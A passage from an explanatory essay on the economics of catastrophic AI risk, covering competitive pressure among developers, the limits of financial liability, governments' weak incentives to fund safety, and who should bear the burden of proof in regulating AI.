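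Competition also favours the least cautious companies. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe, the chance that at least one launches it is about 65%. Growiec and Prettner describe the same pressure after deployment, when firms that would rather keep people in charge may have to hand decisions to AI because their competitors have done so.

Financial liability cannot correct this by itself. At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of extinction imposes an expected cost of $34 trillion on 340 million Americans. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $10 billion. Guerreiro and his coauthors find that taxing the harm could in theory make developers behave efficiently, but such taxes are hard to apply when the law limits firms' liability or when developers consider their systems safer than the rest of society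 does.

Andrew Leigh, the Australian minister and economist who gave the Treasury lecture in May 2026, adds that future generations cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. Every country benefits when one reduces the risk, so governments can leave others to pay for safety. Politicians also get little credit for preventing a disaster. Leigh wants governments to consider how a new technology affects the chance of extinction, as well as jobs and growth.

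Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, responds to the common objection that the American economy now depends on AI investment. He says people should get more comfortable with losing that investment, which amounts to only a year or two of economic growth. He thinks the possible gains and losses from AI itself run to quadrillions of dollars or more. He also argues that a market outcome has no moral authority, and that economists have no more say than anyone else in how to share the gains. By contrast, the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) argues against slowing AI, though it reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the danger above 10%.

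The trials and regulatory approval that Guerreiro and his coauthors recommend would bring real decisions closer to the planner's, but the results would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. With evidence as weak as METR found it, a developer might never get approval if it had to show that the risk was below even 1%. If the regulator had to show that the risk was above 1% instead, it might never be able to refuse.
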